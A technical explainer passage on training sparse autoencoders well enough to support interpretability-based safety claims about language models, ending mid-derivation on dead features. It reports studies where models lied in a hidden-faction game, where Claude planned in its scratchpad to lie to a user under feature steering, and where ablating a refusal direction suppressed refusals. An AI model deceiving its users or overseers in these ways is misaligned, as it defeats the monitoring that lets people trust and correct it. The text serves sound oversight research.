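# When a Sparse Autoencoder Is Trained Well Enough to Support Safety Claims

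## What a sparse autoencoder does and what a safety claim asks of it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites the list of numbers that the language model holds at some point in its computation as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Some features have a recognisable subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in code or people keeping secrets, which is why people who work on AI safety care about SAEs. If some feature becomes active when a model lies, an overseer could watch it, use it to explain a particular lie, or turn it down. Whether a given SAE is good enough for any of these uses depends on its training and on which use the overseer has in mind.

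### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. The layers share a running total called the residual stream. Each layer reads the total, computes something from it and adds the result back. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use for quick experiments, each token's vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers.

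Reading such a network one neuron at a time mostly doesn't work. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs polysemantic. An observer who knows that this neuron is active learns very little about what the model is doing.

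The usual explanation is superposition. A space with 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with the dimension. A network could therefore give each concept its own direction and represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, one active concept looks like faint activity in many others. This interference is small as long as few concepts are active at once.

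*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a small network trained to compress five inputs of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the inputs were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each input was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the general case as a chain of inequalities: far fewer active concepts than neurons, far fewer neurons than concepts, and far fewer concepts than possible combinations of them.

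Superposition, the theory that motivated the search for readable features, is still a hypothesis for large language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has more neurons than it needs, and that methods like SAEs can find readable features where there is no superposition. Some recent work also finds that neurons are more readable than the theory implies. Readable features are therefore weak evidence for superposition.

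### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Suppose the theory is roughly right, and an activation vector $x$ really is a sum of a few directions from a very long list. An SAE tries to learn the list. It has two parts:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder computes one number per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A feature fires when its number in $z$ is above zero. The decoder holds one direction per feature, multiplies each direction by the feature's number and adds everything up to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts all the weights to lower this loss, averaged over a great many activations:

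$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the feature activations (the L1 norm) times a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. The penalty uses this sum because the number of active features, though a more direct measure of sparsity, stays constant until a feature switches off and so gives gradient descent no gradient to follow. Researchers usually fix every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise training could shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without making the activations any sparser.

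In a small invented example, the activation is $x = (3, 4, 1)$, and the autoencoder has four features and a decoder bias of zero.

| Feature | Hoped-for concept | Decoder direction | Encoder weights | Encoder bias | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deception | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | games | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | questions | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
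| 4 | bluffing in a game | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | −2 | 5 | 5 |

The decoder adds 1 × (0, 0, 1) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and gets (3, 4, 1), which matches the input exactly. The activations sum to 6, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the loss is 3.

Features 1, 2 and 3 at strengths 3, 4 and 1 also reconstruct (3, 4, 1) exactly, but their activations sum to 8 and the loss is 4. Training minimises the loss, so it favours the other code, in which the deception feature is inactive even though the activation extends 3 units along the deception direction.

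The loss of the lower-loss code can be reduced further. Lowering both active features by 0.25 adds 0.125 of squared error but removes 0.25 of penalty, which brings the total loss to 2.875. An L1 penalty causes this shrinkage because it lowers the features that should be active as well as those that should be off. At $\lambda = 2$, the best code has feature 3 at exactly zero.

The main SAE designs differ in how they keep the code sparse. The original design, ReLU with L1, uses the penalty above, which shrinks the activations. TopK has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token, zeroing the rest. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) scaled it up to GPT-4. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), applies the same budget to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use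 more features than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes activations below it and leaves the rest at full strength, with a training penalty on the number of active features. Matryoshka SAEs consist of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without the features outside it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) combined them with BatchTopK for its main tests.

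If features 1 and 2 formed the innermost dictionary, they would have to rebuild (3, 4, 0) without the "bluffing" feature, so training would push the deception feature to fire.

### The basic measures

Width is the number of features in the dictionary, and L0 is the average number that are active on one token. The example has a width of 4 and uses 2 features on its single activation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. All three had an L0 below 300.

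Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

A perfect SAE scores 1, and the three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet scored at least 0.65. The measure gives large components more weight than small ones. If the example SAE lost feature 3, its squared error would be 1 against a squared length of 26, so it would still score 0.96 (taking the average activation as zero). An overseer who needed feature 3 could not tell from the score that it was missing.

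Loss recovered looks at what the reconstruction does to the model. The researcher swaps $\hat{x}$ in for $x$, lets the model carry on and measures how well it predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, define it as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the intact model's prediction loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. The trouble is that zeroing the residual stream wrecks a model so thoroughly that almost anything looks good beside it. For their 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues report 98.2% on this kind of measure. They also report that GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

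Feature matching compares directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To look for one dictionary's feature in another, a researcher finds the most similar direction there and checks whether the similarity clears some cutoff. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) does the same with artificial data whose concepts are known by construction, and uses a cutoff of 0.8 in one of its counts. A cutoff like that can be lenient. In the worked example, "games" and "bluffing in a game" are plainly different concepts, but their similarity is exactly 0.8.

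### Four claims about a deception feature

None of these measures mentions safety. People who use SAEs for safety want to say things of a different sort, and they tend to run together four claims that need separate evidence:

- Detection: "this feature fires when the model does X."
- Absence: "the model is not doing X, because the feature is silent."
- Explanation: "this feature explains why the model did X."
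- Control: "changing this feature changes X and little else."

The feature's failure to fire would rule out deception only if the feature fired every time the model deceived, and nobody has evidence for that. In practice, a researcher has a set of examples in which the feature fired on most of the deceptive cases and few of the honest ones. That is enough to justify looking closer when the feature fires, but not to conclude that the model isn't deceiving when the feature doesn't fire.

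Take a feature with the label "deception". Each of the four claims about it can be false while the other three are true.

Detection fails if the feature also fires when the model summarises a spy novel or answers a question about fraud, because its firing no longer shows that the model is deceiving anyone. The feature may still fire on every real lie, in which case its not firing is evidence that the model isn't lying. Real lies may also still depend on it, and turning it down may stop them without affecting the summaries of novels. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. For the usual check on what a feature means, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well passages that activated the feature fitted its description. This tests what the text is about, not whether the model is lying. A detection claim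 about lying needs examples labelled by what the model did, with honest talk about deception among the controls.

It also needs a comparison with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on labelled activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports such a comparison on Google's Gemma-2-27B, where switching from raw activations to SAE features did not clearly improve deception detection.

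The absence claim fails if the model has a kind of lie that the feature misses. In the worked example, the "bluffing in a game" feature fired in place of the "deception" feature on a case that "deception" should have covered. Bussmann and colleagues found a harmless real instance of this problem, called feature absorption, in a small model of children's stories. In a larger dictionary, a feature for female words stopped firing on "Lily" because another feature had specialised in that name. Feature absorption does not undermine the other three claims for the lies that the feature does cover.

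DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found something similar with actual lies in *The Secret Agenda*. They adapted a party game in which the model secretly leads one faction and must tell the other players which side it is on. All 38 models lied at least once. They then examined features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only a feature about secrecy in interactions fired reliably. They call their results preliminary, and the fault may lie more with the labels, which a language model wrote, than with the dictionary. Either way, someone who treated inactive deception features as evidence of honesty would have cleared a model that was lying.

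A feature can fire during a behavior without explaining it, though explanation is the claim people are most tempted to make when they see a feature fire. Suppose the deception feature fires whenever the model lies and never otherwise. Forcing it far above its usual range produces lies, and forcing it below zero, where the SAE never puts it, produces honesty. On one occasion, the model lies about having read a file. A researcher sets the feature to zero, and the model tells the same lie, because other features were enough to produce it. The claims about detection, absence and control all hold, but it is false that the model told this lie because of the feature.

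There is decent evidence that activity and influence come apart in real models. In the full paper on the Claude 3 Sonnet features, reissued as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They then deleted each active feature in turn to see which ones the answer "Sacramento" depended on. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten most influential. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, one of the five that mattered most, was 70th by activity. (They admit to having picked a fairly clean example.)

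Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, ran a smaller test on GPT-2 small. The model had to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right answer is the other name. Some features responded strongly to one name and hardly at all to the rest. Deleting such a feature reduced the model's preference for that name by 0.7, compared with an average margin of 3.7. With fifteen of them deleted at once, the model still got 98% of the sentences right. Rewording the prompts left the features' firing largely intact but considerably weakened their effect on the answer, so a feature can still be a reliable detector when it no longer explains much of the model's behaviour. A single-author study of one small model is weak grounds for generalising, but removing a feature in the case being explained and checking whether the behaviour goes away is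 the right way to test an explanation claim.

A claim to control a behavior can fail because the intervention also damages other behaviors. Suppose a feature is active whenever the model lies and only then, and deleting it on a given occasion removes the lie. Its direction may still overlap with the directions the model uses for tact or fiction, so turning it down could make the model honest but also unable to write a villain.

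The best-known result in this area supports only the first half of the claim. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers held a feature for secrecy or discreetness at five times its highest observed value, and Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. This shows that the feature can influence lying, but not what else changed, and the paper states that none of its results establish that any feature is useful for safety. Sometimes even the first half fails, as when DeLeeuw and colleagues turned features with deception labels up and down in Llama 3.3 70B and the model kept lying about its faction. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

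A proper test of control needs two scores, one for whether the intended fact changed and one for whether related facts stayed the same. For example, one test in Karvonen and colleagues' suite tries to make a model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. A deception feature would need the same kind of test, with many more related facts to check.

### No answer key

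Nobody has a complete list of the concepts that a real language model uses. With such a list, a researcher could check whether deception is on it, whether the dictionary has a feature for deception, and whether that feature fires in every case it should. Templeton and colleagues say that they lack a gold standard for judging a dictionary and use the training loss as a useful proxy. Most of the field also relies on proxies, usually explained variance and L0, and often a language model's rating of how easy the features are to describe.

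An SAE can score perfectly on both proxies, reconstruction and sparsity, and still reveal nothing about the model. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited width and only one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate feature for every possible activation.

Ordinary dictionaries have a less obvious form of the same problem. When feature directions overlap, as Barez and colleagues explain, several different sparse combinations can produce the same activation. For example, both codes for (3, 4, 1) reconstruct the activation exactly, but the deception feature fires at strength 3 in the first and is inactive in the second. The second code has a lower loss because its sparsity penalty is smaller, but no measure of reconstruction can show whether it also matches what the model is doing.

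## How much training data the dictionary needs

More text gives an SAE more activations to train on, and so more chances to learn a rare concept. But it also takes more computing time and, if the researcher saves the activations, a lot of disk space. One activation vector from Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, takes up 8 KiB, so 1.28 billion of them fill 9.5 TiB.

The amount of training data varies widely between studies. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, used 5 to 50 million activations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of GPT-4o, used 136 billion tokens to train a dictionary of 2.1 million features. The Gemma Scope SAEs fall in between, with 4 billion tokens for the narrowest and 16 billion for the widest, according to *The Geometric Wall* (2026).

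### Unique activations and total training

"Amount of data" can mean the number of unique activations or the total number that the SAE trains on, counting repeats. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used each activation once, so the two numbers were the same. If a researcher saves 40 million unique activations and uses each one 32 times, the SAE trains on a total of 1.28 billion. At 4,096 activations per training step, that takes 312,500 steps, the same number as with 1.28 billion unique activations. Repeating the saved activations trains the SAE further on the concepts they contain, but it can't add concepts that are missing from them.

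Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, measured how far replayed data can substitute for fresh data. They trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, using text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The SAEs averaged 32 active features per token. They had four widths, from about 16,000 features (16k) to about 128,000 (128k), and were trained on three total amounts of data, counting repeats. For each combination of width and total, the researchers tried eight amounts of unique data, from all fresh activations down to a small set replayed 128 times. They measured explained variance on a million tokens that none of the SAEs had trained on.

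The table shows the best explained variance for each combination. The number in brackets is the size of the smallest set of unique activations that came within 0.005 of that best value.

| Width | 128M activations in total | 640M in total | 1.28B in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.639 (8M) | 0.652 (20M) | 0.653 (20M) |
| 32k | 0.661 (16M) | 0.680 (40M) | 0.681 (40M) |
| 64k | 0.665 (16M) | 0.700 (80M) | 0.703 (80M) |
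| 128k | 0.673 (16M) | 0.711 (80M) | 0.720 (160M) |

SAEs trained on very small sets of activations did badly, however many times they repeated the data. With 128 million training activations in total, counting repeats, a 32k dictionary scored 0.587 when one million were unique and 0.661 when all were. But the benefit of more unique activations leveled off early. At the largest total, the 32k dictionary did about as well when trained on 40 million activations 32 times as on 1.28 billion unique ones, and the smaller set took 1/32 of the disk space.

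In the last column, the unique data required doubles with each doubling of the width, so it stays at about 1,200 unique activations per feature. The tested dataset sizes also double at each step, so the true requirement could be as little as half that. The 128k dictionary's figure of 80 million at the middle training total is probably too low, because that dictionary gained from longer training as well as from more unique data.

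The flattening seems to extend beyond one setup. Koriagin and colleagues found it at an early and a late layer of the same model, in three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and with both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. It also appeared when they replaced the web pages with mathematical text, where a 32k dictionary needed 80 million unique activations, or with Python code, where it needed 40 million. The exact figures are less certain than the pattern because they come from single training runs without error bars and depend on the 0.005 tolerance. At the middle total, halving the tolerance raises the 32k requirement from 40 to 80 million, and doubling it lowers the requirement to 20 million.

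### A formula for repeated data

Koriagin and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts explained variance (EV) from the width and the data:

$$\mathrm{EV} = E_\infty - A\,D^{-\alpha} - B\,N_{\mathrm{eff}}^{-\beta}$$

$E_\infty$ is the ceiling that an infinitely wide dictionary with unlimited data would approach. $D$ is the width, and the term $A\,D^{-\alpha}$ is the explained variance lost because the dictionary is finite. The last term is the loss from limited data. It depends on $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$, the effective number of activations, which counts repeats at a discount:

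$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R = \frac{N_{\mathrm{total}}}{U} - 1, \qquad R^* = c\,D^{-\gamma}$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique activations, $N_{\mathrm{total}}$ is the total number counting repeats, and $R$ is the number of times the SAE goes over the set after the first pass. The formula assumes that the value of each additional pass decays exponentially. After $R^*$ repeats, another pass is worth about 37% as much as fresh data. Replayed activations are nearly as good as new ones while $R$ is far below $R^*$, but $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ levels off near $U(1 + R^*)$ once $R$ is far above it.

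The fitted values are $E_\infty = 0.760$, $A = 0.328$, $\alpha = 0.486$, $B = 0.440$, $\beta = 0.477$, $c = 103.3$ and $\gamma = 0.526$. They reproduce the measurements if $D$ is in thousands of features and $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is in millions of activations. With these units, the repetition scale $R^*$ is about 24 for the 16k dictionary and 8 for the 128k one, so replay helps wider dictionaries less.

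For a 32k dictionary, $R^*$ is about 16.7. Training for 32 passes over 40 million unique activations ($R = 31$) gives an effective count of about 603 million. The data penalty is 0.021, compared with 0.014 for 1.28 billion fresh activations. With 128 passes over only 10 million unique activations, the effective count falls to 177 million and the penalty rises to 0.037.

The typical error of the fit is 0.0048, almost as large as the 0.005 tolerance that defines the plateau, so the formula can't locate the plateau precisely. In six of the twelve combinations, it put the number of unique activations needed at twice the measured number. When the researchers fitted the formula to the three narrower widths, it predicted the 128k dictionary well at the largest training total but less well at the smaller ones, where that dictionary was undertrained. The formula also holds sparsity fixed, although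 the best width and the best sparsity depend on each other.

### Rare concepts

Explained variance is an average over ordinary text, so common features dominate it. In a dictionary on the plateau, with 1,200 unique activations per feature and 32 features active on each token, the average feature has fired about 39,000 times in the saved set. Many concepts a safety team wants to find are rare in web text, and a concept that appears in the set three times, or not at all, makes no visible difference to explained variance.

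If tokens were independent draws, a concept that occurs with probability $p$ per token would be absent from a set of $U$ tokens with probability

$$(1-p)^U \approx e^{-pU}$$

For a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens, a set of 40 million gives $e^{-0.4}$, or about 67%.

| How often the concept occurs | Chance that it is absent from 40M tokens | From 160M | From 500M |
|---|---|---|---|
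| Once in 10 million tokens | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Once in 100 million | 67% | 20% | 0.7% |
| Once in a billion | 96% | 85% | 61% |

Forty million unique activations are enough for a 32k dictionary's explained variance to level off, but they will probably contain no example of a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens. Repeating the same activations 32 times during training doesn't change that probability.

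The calculation is only a guide, because tokens are not independent. Nerve agents, for example, come up many times on a few pages and not at all on most. Suppose a concept makes up one token in 10 million but appears in runs of 100. A run then starts only once per billion tokens on average, so 40 million tokens of continuous text have about a 96% chance of missing the concept altogether, rather than the 2% the formula gives.

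A concept's presence in the training data does not guarantee it a feature either. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* found features for only about 60% of them in its widest dictionary, even though the SAE's training text closely resembled the model's. The paper then searched for features for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared the results with how often each word occurs in the model's training text. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive features (those that still fire). The widest dictionary had about 12 million alive features, so the threshold was about one occurrence in 12 million tokens. The paper estimates that a dictionary would need about a billion alive features to capture a concept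 that occurs once in a billion tokens.

If the same rule holds for much narrower dictionaries, which the study did not test, a 32k dictionary has an even chance of a dedicated feature only for concepts that occur about once in 33,000 tokens. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens is about 300 times too rare for an even chance, even though 40 million independent tokens would almost certainly include it. For small dictionaries, width may well limit which concepts get a feature much more than the amount of data does.

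A dictionary can capture information even when it has no dedicated feature for it. Anthropic's researchers point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City. This is somewhat reassuring about reconstruction but helps an overseer little, because they would have to know which combination of features to watch for.

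The same researchers reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, the data it needs should grow in proportion to the number of features. The doubling that Koriagin and colleagues found fits this. An older rule requires less data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a TopK SAE on GPT-4 to converge grows with the width to the power 0.65. *The Geometric Wall* applies this exponent to Gemma Scope. If the 16k SAEs needed the 4 billion tokens they were trained on, the million-feature SAEs needed about 60 billion, but they were trained on 16 billion. The proportional rule gives 256 billion. Gao and colleagues counted total training, whereas Koriagin and colleagues counted unique activations, and a 16k SAE may need fewer than 4 billion tokens. But both rules suggest that Gemma Scope's widest dictionaries are less thoroughly trained than its narrow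 ones.

### When the same features come back

Someone who builds a safety case on one feature wants to know whether an SAE trained on more data would still contain it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The comparison covered four SAE designs and three models: Google's Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and the small research model Pythia-160M.

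Reconstruction levelled off early in training. For a 16k BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 80 active features per token, loss recovered was 0.979 at 5 million tokens, 0.985 at 25 and 50 million, and 0.987 at 500 million. Most SAEs score well on this measure, but the small gap between shorter and longer training appears across designs. Scores on other tests showed no clear trend, and some of the variation is benchmark noise. However, feature absorption in the ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B got steadily worse with more data. Koriagin and colleagues also found that absorption rose with more unique data at two of the three widths they checked. More data can therefore improve reconstruction while making some general features less reliable.

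To compare the features themselves, Ghosh and colleagues paired every feature in the smaller-data dictionary with exactly one feature in the reference, choosing the set of pairs with the highest total cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as strictly matched if it was paired with the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

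| Strictly matched features | 5M tokens | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

At 50 million tokens, the Gemma-2-2B BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed about as well as the reference, but 71% of their features had no strict match in it. Without the similarity requirement, many more features matched. The encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 66.6% of features at 5 million tokens and 83.5% at 50 million. But paired features can respond to different things. One pair in a ReLU SAE, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, matched a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with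 a similarity above 0.8, both features fired on comparatives such as "more than".

The amount of training data matters more for some safety claims than for others. An overseer who wants a detector can test the feature on labelled examples, regardless of what a larger training run would have found. But a claim that the feature is part of how the model works looks weaker if ten times more data from the same source would have produced a different set of features.

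The figures don't show how much of the mismatch comes from the data. SAEs trained on identical data from different random starts also learn partly different features, and the matching tables don't compare two SAEs that both trained on all 500 million tokens. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether 28.9% is most of the achievable match or a small part of it. The ReLU figures may also overstate the match. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights, in which case features that barely changed during training would match automatically.

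Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a smaller sample should lead to the same dictionary. It compares an SAE trained on $N$ activations with one trained on a random fraction $q$ of them. The distance between their decoders is

$$d_D = \min_{P}\,\|\bar D_q - \bar D_1 P\|_F$$

where $\bar D_q$ and $\bar D_1$ hold the normalised decoder directions of the two SAEs, $P$ is any reordering of the features, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared differences. The encoders have a distance of the same form. Both distances shrink towards zero as $N$ grows, for any fixed $q$, under four conditions:

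- Common objective: both SAEs have the same design and loss, and draw on the same distribution of activations.
- Statistical consistency: the average loss on each sample converges to the true average loss, uniformly over all possible settings of the weights.
- Optimisation consistency: training gets ever closer to the lowest loss available on its sample.
- Identifiability: every dictionary that reaches the lowest true loss has the same features, up to their order, and clearly different dictionaries do clearly worse.

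Random sampling satisfies the first condition, and enough data should satisfy the second. The third is doubtful because gradient descent on an SAE can get stuck in a poor solution. Identifiability is also doubtful, since more than one dictionary may reach the lowest loss on a real model's activations. Even if all four conditions hold, the theorem only describes a limit, so it can't be used to determine whether 50 million tokens are enough.

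### Were the small runs also short runs?

If the SAE trained on 5 million tokens also took a hundredth as many training steps as the reference SAE, its features might differ from the reference because it stopped early, not because it lacked data. Koriagin and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the total amount of training fixed, but they did not match features between SAEs.

Ghosh and colleagues write that they fixed the number of optimisation steps across budgets and that the SAE uses each selected activation once, in batches of 2,048. These statements are hard to reconcile, because 5 million activations used once make about 2,400 steps, while 500 million make about 244,000. The second figure is standard for this setup; *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which used the same training library, batch size and token count, lists 244,140 steps. To fill 244,000 steps with 5 million activations,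 the SAE would have to use each one about 100 times.

One result suggests that the small runs lasted longer than 2,400 steps. The sparsity penalty in these SAEs increases gradually over the first 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,400 steps would have ended with the penalty at about half strength, and its L0 should have been much higher. But at the strongest penalty setting, the 16k ReLU SAE trained on 5 million tokens had an L0 of 83.4, compared with 84.0 for the reference. The small runs may have replayed their data, or the researchers may have shortened the warm-up. Until someone establishes which, the rise from 2.2% to 28.9% is evidence about the effect of more training in general, and only possibly about the effect of more unique data.

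### Picking the most varied activations

Most of a large sample repeats common material, which is a reason to consider keeping only a small, varied subset. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen.

Random samples had the same distribution of vector lengths as the full stream, but farthest-point samples were biased towards long vectors. On Gemma-2-2B, their average length was 29% above normal at 5 million tokens and 19% above at 50 million. SAEs trained on farthest-point samples reconstructed ordinary activations less well. For the 16k BatchTopK SAE at 5 million tokens, loss recovered fell from 0.979 to 0.951. However, farthest-point sampling scored higher in 79% of comparisons on automated interpretability, which tests whether a language model's description of a feature predicts where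 the feature fires.

That advantage may come largely from sparsity rather than variety. The farthest-point SAE averaged 51 active features per token (its L0) on the evaluation text, while the random one averaged 80. In the same tables, sparser SAEs usually score better on interpretability and worse on reconstruction under either sampling method. A fair comparison would match the two methods on L0. It would also count how many rare concepts each dictionary covers, because an activation far from the others may not represent a concept anyone is looking for.

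### The choice of text

A more direct way to get a feature for some behaviour is to train on text in which that behaviour is common. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tests this on refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request. The paper compares two SAEs trained on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other documents, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The Pile text was put into the model's chat format, so a lack of formatting does not explain the results.

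Earlier work showed that refusal in chat models depends heavily on one direction in the activations. To find it, a researcher subtracts the model's average activation at the end of harmless instructions from its average at the end of harmful ones. The direction is an unusually clear target because it is known to matter before anyone looks at the dictionary.

The Pile SAE represented the refusal direction poorly. It needed more than 32 features to approximate the direction better than a single feature of the chat SAE did. The chat SAE's two leading features fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The corresponding features in the Pile SAE often fired at the end of the assistant's replies and on line breaks in text about chemistry. The two SAEs differed only modestly on the usual measures. On chat data, explained variance was 75% for the Pile SAE and 81% for the chat SAE,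 and loss recovered was 95% and 96%, respectively.

The Pile SAE's closest feature to the refusal direction seemed to track mentions of harm, often firing on words such as "bomb". The researchers suspect that the SAE learned this feature because harmful text is common in the Pile, while harmful instructions are rare. A safety team could easily label the feature "harmful request" after reading a few examples, then find that it also fires on news reports. Removing the feature's direction from the model also did less to prevent refusals than removing the direction of the chat SAE's best feature, which worked slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

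The training text mattered more than whether the activations came from the base model or the chat model. An SAE trained on chat data with the base model's activations reconstructed the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the Pile with the chat model's activations. These results come from one small model, with one training run per dataset, and the researchers present them as preliminary.

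An alternative to special text is to train a larger SAE on more data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* trained its GPT-4o SAE on documents from the model's pretraining data, then used it on conversations with chat versions of the model. The SAE had 64 times as many features as the Qwen SAEs and was trained on 340 times as much data, so a rare concept had a much better chance of getting a feature. Few groups outside the large AI companies can afford training at this scale.

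Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, describe a cheaper method: take a general SAE and continue its training on text about the subject of interest. In one experiment they started with only 9,200 tokens of physics text, used a search model to find 13.9 million related tokens in a general web corpus, and trained a 16k SAE for Gemma-2B on those. Its features covered many more of the rare physics words than those of an SAE that had continued on the whole corpus. They also tried a loss that gives extra weight to the activations that the SAE reconstructs worst:

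$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

$L_i$ is the ordinary loss on activation $i$, and $N$ is the number of activations in the batch. When $t$ is close to zero, the training objective is close to the average loss, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Training with a large $t$ covered more of the rare concepts, but each feature controlled a single concept somewhat less precisely. That is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to catch every instance of a behaviour.

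Repeating the small starting set did not work as well. Several passes over it improved reconstruction of similar physics text but worsened reconstruction of physics questions and answers, which suggests that the SAE had fitted the format of the examples. An SAE trained repeatedly on a few hundred transcripts of a model lying might likewise learn the style of those transcripts, so a team should test any deception feature on lies from a different setting.

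## Dead features and how they are prevented

About 65% of the features in the widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, meaning they never or almost never fired after training. A dead feature takes up as much memory as any other, but it detects nothing and adds nothing to the reconstruction.

### How a feature dies

Training changes a feature only through the activations on which it fires. Let $w_i$ be the encoder weights of feature $i$, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $z_i$ its activation. For one input $x$, the gradients of the squared error are

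$$\frac{\partial \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} -2\,\big(d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})\big)\,x & \text{if } z_i>0\\ 0 & \text{if } z_i=0 \end{cases} \qquad\quad \frac{\partial \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,(x-\hat{x})$$

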